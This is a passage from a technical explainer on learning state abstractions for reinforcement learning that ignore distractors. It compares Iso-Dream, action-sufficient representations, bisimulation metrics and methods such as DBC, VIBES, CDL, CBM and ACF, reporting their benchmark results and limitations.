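3. It adds the weighted average to c and passes the result to the policy.

In symbols, the policy receives

eₜ = cₜ + w₀uₜ + w₁uₜ₊₁ + … + w_τ uₜ₊τ

where the weights w are positive and sum to one. A car that will soon be in the robot driver's lane can thus influence the steering before it gets there.

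In principle, the forecasts give the policy no new information, because the model computes them from the present u. But without them, the policy has to learn both where the other cars are heading and how to drive.

Pan and colleagues tested Iso-Dream in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent had to drive as far as possible along a motorway in 1,000 time steps without hitting barriers or any of the 30 other vehicles. Its reward was the distance covered, minus penalties for collisions and steering. Iso-Dream clearly beat DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer, and it did worse when the researchers removed the forecasts.

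*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports larger tests of an improved version, Iso-Dream++. After 500,000 steps, its average return was about 60, compared with 25 for Denoised MDP and 10 for DreamerV2. Forecasting 5, 10 or 15 steps ahead worked about equally well, with 5 slightly better, and all three did significantly better than no forecast.

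Motorway traffic is like the light at the crossing, because a collision depends on both the agent's position and the other car's. CARLA is therefore a fairer test of Denoised MDP's weak point than RoboDesk, and Denoised MDP did poorly on it. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap between Denoised MDP and Iso-Dream++ to the latter's forecasts. But the two systems also differ in other ways, and we can't tell from the scores whether Denoised MDP had left the other cars out of x. Comparing Iso-Dream++ with and without forecasts gives better evidence of their effect, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

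Real drivers also react to one another, so their movements are not strictly exogenous. Iso-Dream++ handles this with a gate, a small network that determines at each moment whether c should influence the next u. In the examples that Pan and colleagues show, an agent without the gate stayed behind the car in front in heavy traffic because it failed to predict that other drivers would brake if it changed lanes. With the gate, the agent overtook. The gate applies only to the first step of each forecast, since the agent's later positions depend on actions it has not yet chosen. After that step, the forecast again treats the other cars as unaffected by the agent.

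In both versions of Iso-Dream, researchers must decide whether the policy should use the uncontrollable branch. Pan and colleagues gave the branch to the policy for driving. For movement tasks with video playing in the background, they trained the branch to model the video but left it out of the policy. With this setup, Iso-Dream scored 659 on Cheetah Run, compared with 475 for DreamerV2. Both choices relied on prior knowledge of whether the moving things in the picture could affect the best action, which Pan and colleagues list as a limitation.

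## Which variables does a given task need?

Iso-Dream relies on a manual choice about whether its policy receives the uncontrollable branch. *Action-sufficient state representations* and *bisimulation* base such decisions on the reward instead. An action-sufficient representation keeps every state variable that can influence future reward, while bisimulation merges whole states if any given sequence of actions leads to the same rewards from each of them.

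### Tracing influence back from the reward

Huang and colleagues define an action-sufficient state representation (ASR) recursively. A state variable belongs to the ASR if it has either

1. an edge to the reward at the next step, or
2. an edge to a variable at the next step that itself belongs to the ASR.

At the delivery robot's crossing, the traffic light belongs in the ASR because it affects the penalty. If a timer decides when the light changes, the timer belongs too, and so does anything that can reset the timer. The weather belongs because its bonus is part of the reward. The headlamp and the advertising screen don't belong because they affect only the image.

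Applying this rule directly requires the causal graph. For cases where the graph is unknown, Huang and colleagues derive a statistical test, which has the same form as IFactor's test for reward relevance. Let Rₜ₊₁ be the discounted sum of rewards from step t + 1 onward. Under the Markov condition and faithfulness, variable i belongs to the ASR exactly when

sᵢ,ₜ and Rₜ₊₁ are dependent given aₜ₋₁, aₜ and ASRₜ₋₁

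The test keeps a variable only if it adds information about future reward beyond what the last two actions and the previous ASR provide. Suppose the timer also drives a lamp on the control box. The lamp predicts the light, and therefore the reward, without causing either. But it adds no information beyond the timer's previous value, so the test leaves it out.

The test needs some randomness in the environment. If the previous ASR and action fully determine the next ASR, every variable in the next ASR is constant given those two, so even the traffic light fails the test. Exact determinism, which is common in simulators, violates faithfulness. The problem may be less severe for a model that learns from images, because its previous latent state is only an estimate and a new image can still add information.

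### Learning the variables and the graph together

To find the variables in images, Huang and colleagues build the graph into a world model. They multiply the inputs of each part of the model by a *mask*, which ideally has a 1 for every edge and a 0 everywhere else. For state variable i,

sᵢ,ₜ = hᵢ(Dᵢ ⊙ sₜ₋₁, Dₐᵢ ⊙ aₜ₋₁, ηᵢ,ₜ)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a 0 in Dᵢ removes the corresponding variable from the inputs of hᵢ. Dₐᵢ does the same for the action, and other masks represent the edges to the image and the reward.

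The masks belong to a *variational autoencoder*. Its encoder network turns past images, rewards and actions into a probability distribution over latent states, and its decoder network reconstructs the image and reward from a sample. Huang and colleagues train the whole model on a sum of four terms:

- **Reconstruction and prediction.** The latent state has to reproduce the present image and reward and predict the next ones.
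- **Sufficiency.** This term is I(ASR; R | …) − I(rest; R | …), where the dots stand for the conditions in the test above. It increases the information that the ASR carries about future reward and reduces the information in the remaining variables.
- **Minimality.** The model pays a penalty for each variable in the ASR, and for information that the ASR takes from a new image beyond what the model had predicted.
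- **Sparsity.** The model also pays for each edge, and for any mismatch between the ASR and the variables that the masks connect to the reward.

The action-sufficient state representation (ASR) keeps a video background out of the policy's input, but the full latent state still has to reconstruct the image, so the background can take up capacity as it did in Dreamer. Huang and colleagues' proof that the model's parameters can be recovered up to a rotation covers only linear systems.

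### Tests on driving and dodging

Huang and colleagues first tested the method on CarRacing, a game in which the agent steers, accelerates and brakes. The agent loses 0.1 points per frame and gains 1,000/N points for each of the track's N tiles it visits. They trained the model on 10,000 drives with random actions. The ASR included 21 of the model's 32 latent variables, and the policy received only those 21.

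Policies that used the ASR clearly outperformed several alternatives, including Dreamer and the same model without the sufficiency and minimality terms. Each alternative also had 21 latent variables, so the policies' inputs were equal in size. However, this gave the ASR model an advantage, because it had 11 more variables for storing what the reconstruction required.

With natural video in the background, the ASR policies scored 938 with a model-free algorithm and 954 with a model-based one. Dreamer scored 621, and Deep Bisimulation for Control, a method described below, scored 803. The standard errors ranged from 87 to 125. The ASR policies' lead over Dreamer is about twice its standard error, but their lead over Deep Bisimulation for Control is about equal to its standard error and could be due to chance.

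The second test used a scenario from the shooting game VizDoom in which the agent moves left or right to avoid fireballs and earns one point for each time step it survives. A standard Q-learning network given the ASR scored about 400 points more than a network that had memory and received the images. The scores show that the smaller input helped the policy, but not that it contained the right variables, because neither game comes with a list of its true latent variables.

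### Merging states that behave alike

Bisimulation originated in the theory of concurrent computer processes. In an MDP, it allows two states s₁ and s₂ to share a group only if, for every action a,

- R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and
- P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every group G.

Putting every state in its own group satisfies both conditions, so researchers look for the coarsest grouping that does. An agent can plan with those groups instead of the states without losing any reward.

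One way to find the groups is to start by grouping states that have the same immediate rewards, split any group whose members lead to different groups, and repeat until nothing splits. For a robot at the kerb, the first pass separates red from green. A later pass separates timer values because they lead to different colours, but no pass separates states that differ only in the headlamp or the screen.

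This procedure works backwards from the reward, as the ASR definition does, but it can discard more information. Grouping states by the values of their ASR variables satisfies both conditions, because the reward and the next ASR depend only on the present ASR and the action. The coarsest bisimulation therefore never distinguishes more states than the ASR does.

Bisimulation sometimes distinguishes fewer states than the ASR does. Suppose an object sits at position p on a line, the reward depends only on its distance from the centre, and the actions move it inward or outward. The states +p and −p give the same rewards and lead to states that again differ only in sign, so bisimulation merges them. The ASR keeps p whole because p has an edge to the reward and the definition selects whole variables rather than merging their values. If the latent state stored the distance and the side as separate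 variables, the ASR would keep the distance and drop the side. How compact an ASR is therefore depends on which variables the encoder learns.

Whether +p and −p can be merged also depends on the actions. If the actions were "left" and "right", moving left would bring +p closer to the centre and take −p further away, so the two states would no longer be bisimilar. An extension of bisimulation called an *MDP homomorphism* could still merge them by swapping left and right in one of the states.

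### Are ASRs minimal?

Huang and colleagues state that the ASR is a minimal set of state variables sufficient for policy learning. The weather at the crossing is a counterexample to this, as it is to IFactor's similar claim, because it belongs to the ASR but the robot can choose the best action without it. Huang and colleagues show that every ASR variable carries information about future reward, but this doesn't imply their conclusion that the policy needs them all.

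For training data collected with random actions, Huang and colleagues suggest an alternative version of the test, which looks for variables that help predict the action from the return. This version has the same problem. Suppose a sunny day adds 1 point, crossing on green earns 1 point, and a robot at a green light received 1 point in total. If the day was sunny, the point came from the weather, so the robot must have waited. The weather therefore passes the test, although it has no bearing on what the robot should do.

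Bisimulation also keeps the weather, since sunny and cloudy states give different rewards.

| | ASR | Coarsest bisimulation | Needed to choose the best action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advertising screen** | Dropped | Dropped | No |
| **Traffic light** | Kept | Kept | Yes |
| **Weather bonus** | Kept | Kept | No |
| **Sign of p, with inward and outward actions** | Kept as part of p | Dropped | No |

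Keeping the weather variable can still help during training. An agent that estimates values from experience can use it to account for why the same delivery earned more on one day than on another, instead of treating the difference as noise.

### From groups to distances

Exact bisimulation is too strict for most practical problems, because a reward difference of 0.001 is enough to separate two states. A *bisimulation metric* measures how different they are:

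d(x₁, x₂) = maxₐ [ |R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| + γW(P(· | x₁, a), P(· | x₂, a)) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. It uses d as the distance between states, so d appears on both sides of the formula. One can solve for d by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they converge.

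If each action leads to a single next state, W is the distance between the two next states. If γ is 0.9 and an action earns 1 in one state and 0.5 in the other and leads to next states 0.2 apart, the expression in brackets is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68. The metric takes the largest such value over all actions.

In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove that this metric removes distractors in an Ex-BMDP whose reward doesn't depend on the exogenous state. The distance between two observations that differ only in their exogenous part is zero.

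But taking the maximum over actions is impractical when actions are continuous, and it counts differences under actions that no sensible agent would take. Learned versions therefore use an *on-policy* metric, which compares the rewards and transitions that the current policy produces. The on-policy metric loses the guarantee, even if the policy is optimal. Suppose a robot can hand over a parcel now for 0.9 points or one step later for 1 point. With γ = 0.9, both options have a value of 0.9. An optimal policy could hand the parcel over immediately when the advertising screen shows a car, and wait when it shows a shoe. The immediate rewards are then 0.9 and 0, so the on-policy metric puts the two scenes at least 0.9 apart, although they differ only in the advertisement.

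Luo and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds again if the policy ignores exogenous noise. This result is of limited help to an agent that needs the metric to learn such a policy.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which approximates the on-policy metric with a neural network. DBC takes pairs of images from stored experience and trains an encoder φ to minimise

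( ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γW₂(P̂₁, P̂₂) )²

The first term is the distance between the two encodings, and the other two are the target for that distance. P̂₁ and P̂₂ are predictions of the next encodings. DBC assumes they are Gaussian because W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, has a simple formula for Gaussians. The policy learns from the encodings with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. DBC doesn't need to reconstruct the image.

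This loss does not train the encoder to tell states apart until rewards differ. If every reward so far has been zero, an encoder that maps all images to the same point, with identical predictions, satisfies the formula. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) addresses this problem for rewards that are mostly zero or nearly constant. It adds an internally generated reward and *inverse dynamics*, which means predicting the action from the observations before and after it. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) removes the reward from the metric and compares states by what the agent can control. An ASR model also needs rewards to select its variables, but it can learn a latent state before the first reward by reconstructing images.

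Luo and colleagues point out two other ways DBC departs from the theory. Its stored rewards come from earlier policies, although the metric is defined for the current one, and errors in the predicted transitions distort the target distances.

### How much does the metric contribute?

Most studies of metric methods reported only the agent's score, and most of the methods include other training terms that could explain that score. Luo and colleagues therefore compared five methods (DBC, a normalised version of DBC, MICo, RAP and SimSR) under the same conditions. They used 20 simulated control tasks with numerical observations and 14 with camera images, and varied the kind and amount of noise to give 370 configurations in total.

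They also included two baselines without a metric, plain SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP trains its encoder to predict the reward and the next encoding. Predicting the next encoding from the current encoding and action is called *self-prediction*.

To measure how well an encoder ignores distractors, Luo and colleagues defined a *denoising factor*:

DF = (N − S) / (N + S)

S is the average distance between the encodings of two observations with the same task state but different noise. N is the average distance between the encodings of two observations picked at random. If N is 3 and S is 1, the denoising factor is 0.5. A perfect encoder has S = 0 and scores 1, while an encoder whose output doesn't depend on the task state scores about 0.

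SimSR did best on most tasks with numerical observations, and RAP on most tasks with images. But Luo and colleagues kept RAP's published settings, which give part of its distance formula a weight of one millionth, and they note that this almost disables metric learning. DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods, and SAC and DeepMDP were competitive.

DBC has the same prediction terms as DeepMDP plus a metric loss, so comparing the two shows the effect of adding the metric. On Cheetah Run with numerical observations and moderate noise, DeepMDP scored 708 and DBC scored 21. In this implementation, adding the metric made the agent much worse.

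SimSR's success seems to come largely from self-prediction and normalisation. Its score dropped sharply when Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction. They then gave the other methods *layer normalisation*, which rescales each encoding to a standard mean and spread. On a difficult finger-turning task with strong noise, this raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926, compared with 885 for the original SimSR. Across the six tasks in this comparison, DeepMDP with layer normalisation performed about as well as SimSR.

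Luo and colleagues isolated the metric's effect by training a second encoder on the metric loss alone, while a separate SAC agent collected the data. On six tasks with numerical observations, the metric removed some noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't improve the denoising factor. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of scores, because the encoder learned only from the loss under test and the same kind of agent collected the data for every method.

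The study also casts doubt on earlier evidence for metric methods. Many of those tests used greyscale videos as backgrounds, which were hardly more difficult than a plain background, even for SAC. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest setting, but in the Cheetah Run experiment with Dreamer, noise did far less damage than video. A distractor's difficulty therefore depends on whether the model has to reconstruct it. Luo and colleagues tested mostly simulated movement tasks and built every agent on SAC, so their results may not carry over to world models such as Dreamer.

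### Bisimulation without a metric

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, built such a world model. Their method, VIBES, keeps most of Dreamer but replaces image reconstruction with a test of whether the latent state has lost anything important. It maximises the average over time of

log [ p̂(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / p̂_adv(sₜ | entire history) ] + log p̂(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

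The last term favors accurate reward predictions. The ratio compares two predictions of the next latent state. One uses only the previous latent state and action, and the other comes from an *adversary*, a network that also uses all earlier images and actions. If the adversary predicts better, the latent state is missing information that helps predict the next one.

At the crossing, the reward term forces the latent state to include the colour of the light. If the latent state leaves out a countdown next to the light, the adversary can use the countdown in earlier images to predict the next colour more accurately. The encoder has to include the countdown to remove this advantage. Training thus starts from the reward and adds the light, then the countdown, in the same order as the ASR's recursive definition.

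Freed and colleagues prove that if the latent state can capture everything the history reveals about rewards and future latent states, and the training data cover all histories and actions, the best solution groups histories by a bisimulation. But an encoder that stores the entire history also meets the condition on the latent state, so the objective alone doesn't remove distractors. To remove them, the method relies on a bottleneck in which the encoder outputs a vector of length 1 and adds a fixed amount of random noise, limiting how much information can get through. This noise also makes it impossible to meet the condition on the latent state exactly in any realistic task, so the method can only approximate a bisimulation.

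Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six control tasks that combined video backgrounds, changing body colours and a moving camera. The test videos did not appear in training. The table shows average scores after 500,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals. HRSSM, the strongest competitor, adds image masking and a bisimulation loss to a Dreamer-style model.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| **VIBES** | 701 ± 29 |
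| **VIBES without the adversary** | 606 ± 27 |
| **HRSSM** | 599 ± 58 |
| **VIBES architecture with image reconstruction** | 417 ± 49 |
| **DreamerV3** | 277 ± 10 |
| **DBC** | 68 ± 12 |

All three versions of VIBES in the table use self-prediction and normalisation, the two ingredients that Luo and colleagues found effective, so neither can explain why the versions' scores differ. Removing image reconstruction raised the average from 417 to 606, about two thirds of the total improvement, and adding the adversary raised it by another 95 points. The second gain is evidence that a bisimulation objective can also help, at least when it doesn't rely on a learned distance.

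VIBES had its largest lead on Reacher, the task with a target that the agent can't move, scoring 930 against HRSSM's 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that other methods favour what the agent can influence. Without the adversary, VIBES still scored 925, but the version with image reconstruction averaged only 360. Predicting the reward and the next latent state therefore seems to be enough to keep the target in the latent state, as long as reconstruction doesn't compete for capacity.

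Reacher may also provide an example of merging states, as with +p and −p. Freed and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of 20 latent states. The neighbours had different backgrounds but the same arm pose relative to the target, sometimes with the arm and target rotated together around the centre. Such a rotation doesn't change which movements are best. An ASR of joint angles and target coordinates could not merge these states, because it would have to keep each variable whole.

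VIBES had no such lead in a test with a simulated robot arm in front of photographed rooms. It scored 562 at lifting a cube and 757 at turning a tap, compared with 607 and 851 for a version of DreamerV3 with three times as many learned parameters. Neither difference was statistically significant. A much smaller DreamerV3 scored 435 and 105, which suggests that a reconstruction model can handle a complicated background if it is large enough. The background also stayed still within each episode, which made it easier to model than a video.

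The latent states differed more than the scores. In the cube task, 41% of the nearest neighbours in DreamerV3's latent space came from the same room as the original image, compared with 8% for VIBES. The figure would be about 1% for an encoder that ignored the room entirely, so VIBES removed most but not all of the background information.

Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the latent state is specific to one reward function, so the encoder has to learn a new latent state when the reward changes.

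## Should an abstraction keep everything controllable or only what the reward needs?

An agent that kept only what the old reward required may lack a variable it needs when the reward changes. If the robot in CDL's example of two doors and a wall clock first learns to open door A, an abstraction learned from that reward keeps door A and drops door B and the clock. That abstraction is useless if the robot then has to open door B, because it doesn't record door B's angle.

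An abstraction learned from the dynamics alone keeps both doors and drops only the clock. The robot can use this abstraction to open either door, but it has to track door B even when only door A matters.

### How CDL builds its abstraction

CDL starts with a given list of state variables. To test whether variable i affects variable j, it predicts j's next value twice, once from the action and all current variables and once with i left out. If the prediction is clearly worse without i, CDL draws an edge from i to j. It measures how much worse by the drop in the average log-probability of the true value, which estimates a conditional mutual information.

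From the finished graph, CDL keeps the controllable variables c and the action-relevant variables v. Their future doesn't depend on anything else:

P(c′, v′ | c, v, a) = P(c′ | c, v, a) · P(v′ | v)

An agent can therefore plan with c and v alone. For a new task, it has to learn only a new reward predictor, and the dynamics model stays the same.

Wang and colleagues, who developed CDL, limit this to *actively accomplishable* tasks, in which the reward depends only on c, v and any extra inputs the task supplies, such as the place where an object has to go. A reward for opening door A only when the clock shows 1 pm doesn't qualify, because the abstraction has dropped the clock. They point out that if the agent had to be ready for every possible reward, it couldn't drop any variable, and they assume that few practical rewards depend on action-irrelevant variables.

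The delivery robot is a reason to doubt that assumption, because CDL drops the traffic light, which the robot needs to see. Someone could supply the light as an extra input, but only if they knew beforehand that it matters, and the abstract model still couldn't predict when the light will change.

"Task-independent" thus means that the abstraction works for any reward within a certain class. Driving in traffic is outside that class.

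### Tests with coloured objects and a robot arm

Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two simulated environments. The "chemical" environment has ten objects, each with a position and one of five colours. An action changes the colour of one object, which can trigger colour changes in others according to a hidden graph. The positions vary at random and affect nothing, so the correct abstraction keeps the ten colours and drops the 20 position coordinates.

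In the manipulation environment, a robot arm works at a table with three cubes and three markers. The arm can move one cube. The second is fixed and the third moves at random, but both are action-relevant because they can block the arm. The markers move at random and never touch anything. The correct abstraction keeps 14 of the 23 variables.

The researchers compared CDL with *dense* models, which predict every variable from all the others. On familiar states, all the models predicted about equally well. They then put the objects or markers in positions that had not occurred in training, and scored only the predictions of variables that these positions don't affect. CDL's accuracy hardly changed, while the dense models' accuracy fell by 60 to 90% in some of the more complex settings.

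In the chemical environment, the unfamiliar positions had a standard deviation of 1,000, compared with about 0.01 in training. One dense model, a graph neural network, still performed about as well as CDL at a standard deviation of 100 with the simplest graph and at 10 with the other two. In the manipulation environment, however, the same model did badly at a standard deviation of 1, which is just enough to put most markers off the table. So dense models do pick up spurious correlations, but how much this hurts performance depends heavily on the environment and the size of the shift.

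CDL recovered the chemical graphs almost perfectly. In the manipulation environment, it classified 90% of the possible edges correctly, but most pairs of variables have no edge between them. It found only 61% of the edges that do exist, although 98% of the edges it drew were correct. It mainly missed effects of the two obstacles, because the arm rarely hit them. A single edge is enough to keep an obstacle in the abstraction, but with some edges missing, the model will still mispredict some collisions. These figures also use the threshold that best matched the true graph, which is unknown outside a test.

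In *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) try to improve the data used to correct the causal graph. Their agent looks for situations where its actions strongly influence the next state, according to the causal model, and uses the resulting data to correct the graph. They report more accurate graphs and faster learning than other causal methods across six environments.

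Wang and colleagues then froze the dynamics models and had agents learn four new tasks: matching colours, reaching a point, lifting the movable cube and stacking it on the fixed one. CDL learned lifting and stacking faster than the dense models. Its advantage was less clear on matching and reaching, which are easier and give the agent frequent feedback. Its policies also generalised best to unfamiliar states. All four tasks are actively accomplishable, so the results support Wang and colleagues' claim for that class of rewards but don't show how often useful tasks fall outside it.

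### What if everything affects everything?

CDL can drop variables only if the graph has enough missing edges. In a third environment, where objects on a small grid push and block one another, every variable affects every other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CDL has no advantage over a dense model there.

Standard robot benchmarks may be closer to that grid than to the table with markers. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) examined eight simulated control tasks, including Cheetah Run. They calculated how a tiny change in each current variable would alter each variable at the next step, and counted the pairs with zero effect throughout their sample. Four tasks had no such pairs, and in the other four they made up 5% to 19% of all pairs.

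Every component of the action also affected every state variable at some point. By CDL's definitions, all the variables in these tasks are therefore controllable, so its abstraction would drop none of them. CDL could still be useful for robots, because the simulator's state covers only the robot and the objects it handles, while a real room also contains unrelated objects such as clocks. The result suggests that the variables CDL drops would mostly describe the robot's surroundings, and very few would describe its body.

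Pandaram and colleagues found that independence was often temporary. When a robot finger spins an object, the two affect each other during contact and move separately afterwards. A model could use a different graph in each situation, but then it has to recognise the situation correctly. Wang and colleagues tested one such model, which picks a single influence on each variable according to the current state. Its accuracy with the simplest chemical graph fell from 88% on familiar states to 36% on unfamiliar ones, while CDL stayed at 97%. The limit of one influence per variable was part of the problem, so a model that switches graphs without that limit might do better.

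### Sharing the dynamics but not the abstraction

An agent can learn one model of the dynamics for all tasks and still use a small abstraction for each. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM) to do this in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*. Several of them had worked on an earlier method, CDL, and they use the traffic light as an objection to it.

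CBM learns the dynamics graph once. For each task it then applies CDL's test to the reward, checking which variables make the reward harder to predict when left out. It keeps those variables and all their ancestors in the dynamics graph. With a correct graph, this gives the same variables as an ASR, but a new task requires only a new reward model. In the example with the doors, assuming that nothing else affects the doors or the clock, the methods keep these variables:

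| Task | Abstraction learned for door A | CDL | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open door A** | Door A | Both doors | Door A |
| **Open door B** | Door A (fails) | Both doors | Door B |
| **Open door A at 1 pm** | Door A (fails) | Both doors (fails) | Door A and the clock |

Combining CBM's abstractions for every actively accomplishable task would give exactly CDL's abstraction, because anything that influences one of CDL's variables is itself one of CDL's variables. CBM keeps only the variables the present task needs, while CDL also keeps those that other tasks in the class might need. The number of these extra variables grows with the number of things the agent can control.

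CBM also models the dynamics differently. CDL predicts the next value directly, which works poorly for contact, because an object stays still until the gripper touches it and then suddenly moves. CBM instead learns to score candidate values and picks the one with the highest score. In an environment with several blocks, this raised the accuracy of the graph only from 87.5% to 90.5%. But the share of variables that the abstraction correctly kept or dropped rose from 53% to 96% for picking up a block, and from 60% to 96% for stacking. Small errors in the graph can affect the abstraction this much because one false edge brings in a variable and all its ancestors. This comparison used the true reward variables, so it measures only errors in the dynamics.

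Predicting 25,000 transitions by scoring candidates took 163 seconds with the researchers' settings, compared with 6 seconds for direct prediction. Scoring a quarter as many candidates took 48 seconds and was almost as accurate.

### How much smaller were CBM's abstractions?

Wang and colleagues don't give an overall ratio, but their stacking task shows which variables account for the reduction. The task has three movable blocks, and the robot needs only one. They added 20 variables that respond to the action but affect nothing else, and 20 that vary at random. CDL dropped the random variables but kept the two spare blocks and all 20 controllable ones. CBM dropped those too, so its abstraction was at least 22 variables smaller than CDL's. Most of that difference comes from variables added to expose CDL's weakness, so the reduction might be much smaller for a typical robot.

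The smaller abstraction helped the agent learn. CBM learned at least as fast as CDL on all five tasks, even though the researchers gave CDL the improved dynamics model too, so that the two methods differed mainly in their abstractions. On picking, Cheetah and Walker, CBM came close to an agent that received the correct abstraction from the start. The gap between methods was largest on the hard tasks. In one of these, the robot has to pull a distant block closer with an L-shaped tool and then put the block in a pot. After 40,000 episodes, the agent without any abstraction had learned only to grasp the tool.

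The researchers also replaced all the variables that a task doesn't need with random noise. CBM's success rates for picking and stacking stayed about the same, while CDL's fell because its policy still received some of those variables. CDL's argument against dense models therefore also applies to CDL, because a policy can come to depend on any input it receives, including one that the agent controls.

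Only the picking and stacking tasks shared a pretrained dynamics model. In the other three tasks, CBM learned the dynamics from scratch along with the policy. The experiments are therefore better evidence for small abstractions than for reusing the dynamics across many tasks. CBM also can't select a variable until its data show how that variable affects the reward. If the robot never tried door A at 1 pm, the data would give CBM no basis for keeping the clock.

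### Finding the controllable variables in pixels

CDL and CBM both need someone to list the state variables. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2026), in *From Pixels to Factors*, try to find them in images with Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF). Their example is a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. The lamp occasionally changes by itself. Comparing the result of pressing the power switch with the result of doing nothing isolates the power variable, and the same comparison for the other switch isolates the colour variable.

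Let a₀ be the action of doing nothing, x the image and s the underlying state. If action a affects only factor j, then

log [ T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀) ] = log [ T(sⱼ′ | s, a) / T(sⱼ′ | s, a₀) ]

Every other factor has the same probability with or without the action, so it cancels. The unknown relation between states and pixels cancels too. ACF trains an encoder along with one classifier per action, which distinguishes that action's effects from those of the other actions. Each latent variable contributes a separate term to the classifier's score. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that competition between the classifiers leads each one to rely on a different latent variable. Two other training terms make the latent state useful for predicting the next state and for inferring the action.

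They tested ACF on 32 × 32 pixel images from four simple grid worlds. Each score below is the share of a true factor's variation that its matching latent variable explains, corrected for what the other true factors already reveal. A perfect score is 1. GCL, a general contrastive method for separating factors, was the strongest baseline.

| Environment | ACF | GCL |
|---|---|---|
| **Grid2D**, moving in four directions | 0.996 | 0.982 |
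| **FourRooms**, turning and moving | 0.792 | 0.151 |
| **Taxi**, carrying a passenger | 0.635 | 0.532 |
| **DoorKey**, using a key to open a door | 0.494 | 0.402 |

ACF has a large lead only in FourRooms, where "forward" changes a different coordinate depending on which way the agent faces. A method that assumes one fixed sparse graph scored zero there, which fits Pandaram and colleagues' finding that independence depends on the state. In the other three environments, the confidence intervals of ACF and GCL overlap. On a second measure, calculated by removing latent variables one at a time, ACF also has a clear lead in DoorKey.

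The comparison with doing nothing may contribute less than the lamp example suggests. When the researchers removed it in DoorKey, the score fell from 0.565 to 0.508, a difference within the margin of error. Removing the term for predicting the next state lowered the score to 0.199.

Factors chosen by an expert worked best for planning in Taxi, and ACF's came second. An algorithm that learns a causal graph also worked much better with ACF's variables than with the other methods' variables. This is an encouraging sign that methods like CDL could one day start from images, although Taxi is a small test, a 5 × 5 grid with one passenger.

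ACF does not need a list of variables, but it does require that the agent be able to do nothing, that its actions have visible effects within one step, and that the training data cover the possible states and actions. The researchers also chose the number of latent variables for each environment.

ACF can miss the same variables as CDL, and it can also miss some that CDL would keep. In DoorKey, the agent has to know where the door is to open it, but the door's position stays fixed throughout an episode, so ACF has no contrast from which to isolate it. CDL would keep the position as action-relevant. In the first version of the ACF paper, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) acknowledge that an agent may need variables that it can't control in one step, or at all.

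CausalDreamer avoids the choice by keeping all four groups of information. Jha and colleagues trained it on 200 tasks and compared it with the world model they had started from. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the average across ten of the training tasks rose from 0.175 to 0.199. The score on one finger-turning task rose from 0.067 to 0.237, but the score on a maze task fell from 0.524 to 0.398.

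They also tested six altered versions of familiar tasks, such as pushing a banana instead of a cube. Without further training, CausalDreamer averaged 0.307 on these, compared with 0.246 for the original model. In four entirely new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random actions, so keeping all the information was not enough there.

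## How is the four-way split learned from images and rewards?

The agent has to learn the split from only images, actions and rewards, because camera images don't come with labeled state variables. Three methods from 2021 to 2023 do this by modifying Dreamer's world model. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) learns two parts, Denoised MDP up to three, and IFactor all four.

### Dreamer's training objective

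Dreamer's world model, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dream to Control*, consists of four networks:

- an encoder, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which infers the latent state from the new image
- a transition model, q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which predicts the latent state without the new image
- a decoder, q(oₜ | sₜ), which reconstructs the image
- a reward predictor, q(rₜ | sₜ)

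They train together to maximise the sum over time of

log q(oₜ | sₜ) + log q(rₜ | sₜ) − β KL( p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) )

The first term increases as the reconstructed image gets closer to the original. The decoder outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution with a fixed standard deviation. When the standard deviation is 1, the log-probability is minus half the squared error, summed over all pixel values, plus a constant. The second term does the same for the reward, which is a single number.

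The third term contains a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log p − log q over samples from p, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means d apart, it is d²/(2σ²). This term trains the transition model to predict what the encoder will infer. It also penalises the encoder for taking information from the image that the transition model could not predict.

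Storing a detail therefore raises the objective if it improves the predictions of image and reward by more than it adds to the KL term. Suppose a background video fills 10,000 of the 12,288 numbers in a small colour image, and storing some of it lowers the squared error by 0.01 per number. The better image prediction adds ½ × 10,000 × 0.01 = 50 to the objective, whereas lowering the squared error of the reward prediction from 0.25 to zero adds only 0.125.

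Dropping the image term doesn't solve the problem. When Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer to predict only rewards, it did not learn enough to solve their tasks. With a contrastive objective, which trains the model to match each latent state with its own image among others, Dreamer solved about half of them. Image reconstruction worked best on most tasks.

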